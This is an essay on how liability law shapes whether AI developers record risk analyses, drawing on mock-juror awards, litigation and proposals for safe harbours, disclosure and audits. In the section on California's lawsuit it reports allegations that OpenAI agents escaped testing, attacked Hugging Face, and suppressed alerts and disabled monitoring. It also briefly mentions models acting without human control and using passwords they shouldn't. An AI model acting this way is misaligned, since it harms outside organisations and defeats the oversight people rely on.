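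A developer can usually keep confidential legal advice, and its requests for that advice, out of discovery. The protection doesn't cover facts, so an engineer can't hide a failure rate by sending it to a lawyer. But a developer could ask its lawyers to run the whole risk review and then argue that the analysis was legal advice. To keep that protection, it might have to withhold the analysis from some of the engineers who need it.

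### Why a developer might prefer not to know

A company can avoid creating such evidence by not looking for the danger. It may be reluctant to look even without the threat of lawsuits, because bad results can hurt its reputation and attract public scrutiny. Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits strengthen this reluctance. A company that investigates a risk can cite the investigation to show that it took care, but it also gives victims evidence that the product is harmful and that the company knew.

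Ramakrishnan cites Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), on the same problem in the chemical industry. Someone with cancer who sues a chemical manufacturer has to prove that the chemical caused the disease. That can take years of research, which the manufacturer is usually in the best position to do. If the manufacturer never does it, the victim may have no case.

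The comparison fits some AI failures better than others. When an agent wipes a disk, the user notices, and the command is often in a log. But when someone becomes delusional after months of conversation with a chatbot, no one can tell from that one case whether the person would have become delusional without the chatbot. The best evidence would come from comparing many users over time, and only the developer has their conversations.

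The same incentive can affect how a developer releases a model. A cyberattack that uses a hosted model may be traceable through the developer's logs. But if the developer has published the weights, a criminal can run a private copy, and the victims may never prove which model was involved. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives the developer a reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier kind of release. Under negligence law, the developer at least has to weigh that advantage against the chance that a court will find the release itself careless.

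Regulators can require makers of cars and chemicals to run tests and file reports, so these companies can't rely entirely on not knowing about a risk. AI developers face less of this pressure. The new American state laws and the European code cover catastrophic risks, but not a fault that wipes 100 people's disks a day.

Switching to strict liability wouldn't solve the problem, because evidence of carelessness could still bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that the model caused the harm would also become more damaging to the developer, because the victim could win without proving fault.

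### How many accidents must an analysis prevent?

We can roughly measure the incentive using the median awards in Viscusi's experiments with mock jurors. In his scenario, the company paid $800,000 in compensation for each fatal accident. Adding the median punitive award to this gives the company's liability per accident, which we can use to calculate how many accidents an analysis would have to prevent before it saved the company money.

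| What the company did | Liability per accident | Accidents the analysis must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis | $1.8 million | |
| Valued deaths at court awards | $4.3 million | More than 58% |
| Valued deaths at the regulator's figure | $10.8 million | More than 83% |
| Explained the benefits of its analysis | $1.8 million | Any |

The 83% is five sixths, because $1.8 million is one sixth of $10.8 million. A company that does the full analysis saves money only if it has less than a sixth as many accidents as it would otherwise have had.

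Suppose a company has ten faults, each of which will kill one person unless it is fixed. If the company analyses none of them, it pays $18 million for the ten deaths. If it analyses all ten and fixes eight, it saves eight lives but pays $21.6 million for the two remaining deaths, which is $3.6 million more.

This calculation is close to a worst case for analysis because it assumes that every accident leads to a lawsuit that the company loses, that every jury sees the analysis and awards the median amount, and that judges leave the awards alone. In practice, companies settle many cases, and judges reduced or overturned most of the largest awards against car makers. If only one jury in five saw the analysis, the analysis would have to prevent half the accidents. If the law also limited punitive damages to three times the compensation, it would have to prevent about 13%.

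Other assumptions favour doing the analysis. The calculation leaves out the cost of doing the analysis and fixing the faults it finds. It also uses medians, although a company worried about one enormous verdict might care more about the largest awards. And the medians come from mock jurors, so they can't predict what a particular jury would do.

When the company explained what its analyses had achieved, its liability fell back to $1.8 million, and preventing even one accident would save it money. This explanation relied on real safety improvements that the analyses had led to, so a persuasive lawyer couldn't have achieved the same result alone. A developer that stops recording its decisions would find it hard to prove anything similar.

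### When records help the developer

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. According to Ramakrishnan's account of *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that Sam Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, squeezing months of planned safety tests into one week, and that he overruled staff who wanted more time.

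OpenAI replied that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It pointed to the results it publishes. It also said it had built safeguards into its models and updated them in response to tests after release.

Both sides therefore need OpenAI's records. Test plans, dated results and the reasons for the release could show whether a week was enough. Without them, jurors would have to choose between the family's account and the company's assurances. Ramakrishnan found that AI developers sued over a model's dangerous behaviour have consistently argued that they took reasonable precautions. That defence is much weaker without evidence of those precautions.

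Records should help a careful developer more than a careless one, and the law ought to encourage that. But even a careful developer will have some worrying documents. If 20 people assess an uncertain risk, one of them may well write that they want another month of tests, and if the system later harms someone, the victim's lawyers will show the jury that message. A company could discourage such messages, but it would then lose the warnings that turn out to be right.

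### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that it misled the public about its safety practices and that its experiments are a public nuisance.

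Many of the facts in the case came from OpenAI. The table draws on the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* and Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

| What the state alleges | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI told the attorney general's office |
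| OpenAI learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later | OpenAI's own account |
| Agents working inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | An OpenAI report in October |
| Models become harder to supervise as they become more capable | OpenAI research published in November |
| The attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI put growth before safety | The state's interpretation of events |

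A company's lawyer might conclude from this table that OpenAI should have published less. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. The company also didn't have to publish research on how hard its models are to supervise.

But OpenAI's silence also let the state accuse it of hiding incidents. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators, leaving more than 50 undisclosed. Some of these may have been trivial, and the two counts may use different definitions. Still, OpenAI could have avoided the accusation by publishing a short description of each incident.

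The claim about misleading the public depends on the difference between what OpenAI said and what it knew. A developer can narrow that difference by disclosing more or by making fewer promises about safety. The lawsuit gives developers a reason to do either, although only disclosure helps people protect themselves.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

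OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a fuller statement, in which OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also said it had worked constructively with the attorney general's office. The statement is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI told the public nothing, but it doesn't explain what happened to the documents the state wanted. Only 47 days passed between the subpoena and the lawsuit, so part of the dispute may be about how quickly OpenAI had to respond.

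The financial risk depends on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI defendants. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but could reach $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million users who had relied on misleading statements. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works.

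Other developers face similar claims. Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX four days before California sued. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several of these companies were investigating incidents in which models had acted without human control. It lists an attempted hack of a university library and a false report to the Philadelphia police, both of which had reached the news only weeks earlier. A developer considering such an investigation could reasonably expect a lawsuit to cite it.

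### Do AI developers avoid writing things down?

No public proof exists that an AI developer has avoided recording risks because it feared lawsuits. California alleges that OpenAI withheld information, which is a different problem from not recording it. If the allegations are true, OpenAI must have kept some record of its losses of control, because it could count more than 80 of them.

Outsiders can't tell whether the large developers calculate if a fix is worth its cost and keep the results private, or never do the calculation. If developers do keep the results private, outsiders also can't tell whether they are worried about juries, competitors, attackers or bad publicity.

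Cybersecurity offers some evidence of what lawyers do when a company expects to be sued. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements, and tightly restricted who at the company could see the findings. The lawyers did this to keep the investigation out of court, but it meant the company learned less from the breach. AI companies hire similar lawyers and face similar claims, so some of them have probably received similar advice.

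Still, lawsuits haven't stopped AI developers from publishing failures that a car maker in the 1970s would have kept private. More than a year after the Raine family sued, OpenAI was still publishing tests in which its models failed to mention obstacles, and Anthropic was publishing the rate at which a model used passwords it shouldn't have. But developers mostly publish how often a model fails, and disclose little about what a fix would have cost or why they decided against it, which is the part jurors have punished most.

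Discovery in cases like Raine may eventually provide better evidence. If a developer's internal estimates became vaguer after August 2025, or its lawyers began attending every risk review, fear of lawsuits would be a likely reason. The memos in which GM told staff to avoid words such as "defect" became public only because a regulator obtained them.

### Viscusi's safe harbour

Viscusi proposes a safe harbour for companies that analyse risks properly. To qualify, a company would have to follow the procedures that federal agencies use to assess regulations, and value each death at the transport department's figure. If its analysis showed that a safety measure wasn't worth the cost, the company could present the analysis in its defence, but the victim's lawyers couldn't introduce it themselves. A company would get no protection if it left out a measure that its own analysis showed was worth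 the cost.

This would protect the developer of the pharmacy agent, whose $200 million fix would prevent ten deaths worth $142 million. It would also give the developer a reason to keep its estimate of deaths low. The protection would still apply at 14 deaths, where the fix's benefit is $199 million, but not at 15, where it is $213 million. When the true failure rate could be five times the estimate, a developer could easily find a respectable method that gives 14.

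Viscusi suggests that companies might file their analyses with the transport department, which could review and approve them. No American agency has that role for general-purpose AI models, and an agency that took it on would need staff who could check both failure rates and dollar values.

The safe harbour also wouldn't protect an analysis that favours a fix, even though those are the most important warnings to write down. Suppose an engineer calculates that a fix is clearly worth making, and managers postpone it for two months. If someone is harmed in the meantime, the victim's lawyers can use the analysis. That is fair to the victim, but engineers would still have a reason not to record the most serious problems. One solution would be to protect the analysis if the company made the fix by a stated date.

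A broad safe harbour could also hide defects from the public. Ramakrishnan cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds showing that investigations by injured drivers' lawyers have helped to start car recalls. These lawyers could investigate less if companies could keep most safety documents out of court.

A 2005 law gives American hospitals narrower protection. They can send analyses of medical errors to specialist safety organisations, and victims' lawyers generally can't use those analyses, though patients' medical records remain available. An equivalent rule for AI could protect a developer's discussion of costs and its dollar values, but leave its test results and incident logs open to discovery. This would reassure developers a lot if jurors object mainly to the price on a life, but much less if they object to the company having known that people would die. Viscusi's experiments didn't separate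 these two objections.

### Confidential reports

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been encouraged to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish people, except when they concern accidents or crimes.

New York's RAISE Act will require AI developers to give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The research institute LawAI argues that compulsory incident reports help governments learn about events that companies might prefer not to disclose.

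Even if a regulator promises not to publish a report, a judge may still order the company to hand over its own copy in a lawsuit. American courts have disagreed about this even for airlines. After a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal court in Florida gave pilots' safety reports some protection from discovery. After a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, another federal court refused to protect such reports.

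Reports would also be hard to keep anonymous. NASA receives reports from thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A report that hundreds of agents had escaped from a test and attacked another company would reveal which company wrote it, even if it left out the name.

Confidential reporting suits near misses best, because nobody needs compensation and other developers can learn from what went wrong. It is a poor substitute for telling users about a fault that could hurt them. If a developer reported the deletions to a regulator but not to its customers, the customers would not know they needed better backups.

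### Industry standards as a partial shield

In *Swords and Shields*, law professor Gary Marchant (2025) argues that a maker of self-driving cars should be able to use compliance with standards written by private organisations as a partial defence, and that victims should be able to use non-compliance as evidence of carelessness. Neither compliance nor non-compliance would decide the case, but standards could be especially useful when a jury considers punitive damages, since a company that followed careful expert advice is less likely to have acted recklessly.

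A standard could require companies to write a risk analysis. Jurors might then see the analysis as an ordinary part of careful engineering, and its absence as suspicious. If following the standard ruled out punitive damages altogether, the company with an analysis in the example based on Viscusi's medians would pay $800,000 per accident, compared with $1.8 million for the company without one. The analysis would save the company money even if it prevented no accidents. A partial defence would have a smaller effect in the same direction.

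Marchant thinks private standards suit self-driving cars because expert committees can revise them faster than a government agency can revise its rules. NHTSA's vehicle standards also have to rely on objective, repeatable tests, which are bad at catching unexpected situations. One private standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise when no part of the car has failed. Many AI failures are similar. For example, the computer may be working normally when the model deletes the wrong folder.

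Standards can also be out of date, contradict one another or not exist. Marchant quotes Harry Philo, a lawyer for injured people, who wrote that standards "represent a compromise between the safe and unsafe practice". Companies supply many members of the committees that write standards, so they could write a weak standard and then cite it in their defence when sued. Marchant, who chairs a committee writing a standard on how organisations govern AI, replies that academics, government employees and nonprofits take part too. That helps only if they have enough votes and technical knowledge to block a weak standard.

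### Europe's disclosure rules

The European Union is trying to discourage secrecy with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they weren't negligent.

Under the directive, a person who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm. An agent wiping its user's home folder would probably count as such a malfunction.

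A developer therefore gains little by hiding its failure estimates from a European court. Most European countries also don't award punitive damages, so a record showing that the developer knew about a risk is less likely to greatly increase what it owes. If a developer pays roughly the same compensation for an accident whether or not it analyzed the risk, any accident the analysis prevents saves it money.

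But a court can't order a company to disclose an estimate it never made. The presumption for obvious malfunctions makes ignorance less of an advantage, because the victim doesn't need the company's documents. Ramakrishnan wants American courts to adopt a similar rule in negligence cases, so that a clear malfunction would be enough to put the case before a jury. The developer would then need its own records to show that it had been careful. Neither rule would help much when the failure is subtle, such as medical advice that is slightly wrong for a few patients.

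The directive also leaves out many losses, because it compensates only individuals and doesn't cover the destruction of data used for work. It could cover a family's lost photographs, for example, but not a business's lost customer database.

### Making records compulsory

A legislature could also penalise developers for failing to investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that injures someone and didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. By Viscusi's medians, if an analysis would prevent half of the accidents, the extra damages would have to be $3.6 million per accident to make doing it cheaper than skipping it. If it would prevent none, they would have to be $9 million.

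Wagner proposed that a chemical manufacturer that hadn't done basic safety tests should have to show that its product didn't cause the victim's illness, instead of the victim having to show that it did. For AI, the same rule would work best for the harms that are hardest to trace, such as delusions after long conversations with a chatbot. It would also be hard on developers, since many people who use a chatbot for months would have become ill anyway.

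Both proposals take effect only after someone has been hurt, has sued and has won. A law requiring written risk records would apply earlier. It would also make a record less damaging, because the developer could truthfully tell jurors that every company had to write one. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to go beyond incident reports and require developers to monitor new models during training and testing. A company that already pays for such monitoring has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay too, but that doesn't make the requirement a bad one.

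Developers might respond to a law requiring these records by writing almost nothing informative. A form that lists the likelihood of file deletion as "low" and the safeguards as "appropriate" would satisfy a badly written law. A useful law would require a range of failure rates, the number of uses that could trigger the failure, the cost of the best available fix and the reason for rejecting it. Developers who had to write all this down would worry even more about how a jury would read it. The requirement would therefore work better with a narrow safe harbour that kept the reasoning, but not the failure rates, out of a decision on punitive damages.

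Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can fully remove the incentive to avoid evidence, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks before anyone is harmed, with independent people checking that they do.

### Outside auditors

A legislature could encourage outside checks without making them compulsory. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that injures someone should pay extra damages if it had not employed competent, independent experts to investigate its risks periodically.

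Unlike a court, an auditor can notice that a record is missing before anyone gets hurt. It could pick a known failure, such as the wrongful deletions, and ask for the estimated rate, the options the developer considered and the name of the person who accepted the risk, and it wouldn't have to publish the answers.

The auditors may not be independent enough to press for them. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the large AI companies founded many of the leading organisations that test models, and that some may still own shares in those companies. These organisations also need developers to give them access to models. An auditor that a developer chooses, pays and can replace has similar reasons to be lenient. Ramakrishnan would give directors a stronger reason to hire credible outside investigators by making them personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had never done so.

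Audits also create documents. An auditor's report that a developer knew about ten deaths a year and had no written reason for accepting them could hurt the developer more than its own memo, because the report comes from an outsider. Developers may therefore want auditors to deliver criticism by telephone rather than in writing, much as lawyers have limited what data-breach investigators write. A law on audits could prevent this by requiring auditors to publish the number of each developer's serious known failures that have no written estimate or explanation. A victim's lawyers would learn little about any particular failure from that number, but the public could see which developers had chosen not to assess the risks.
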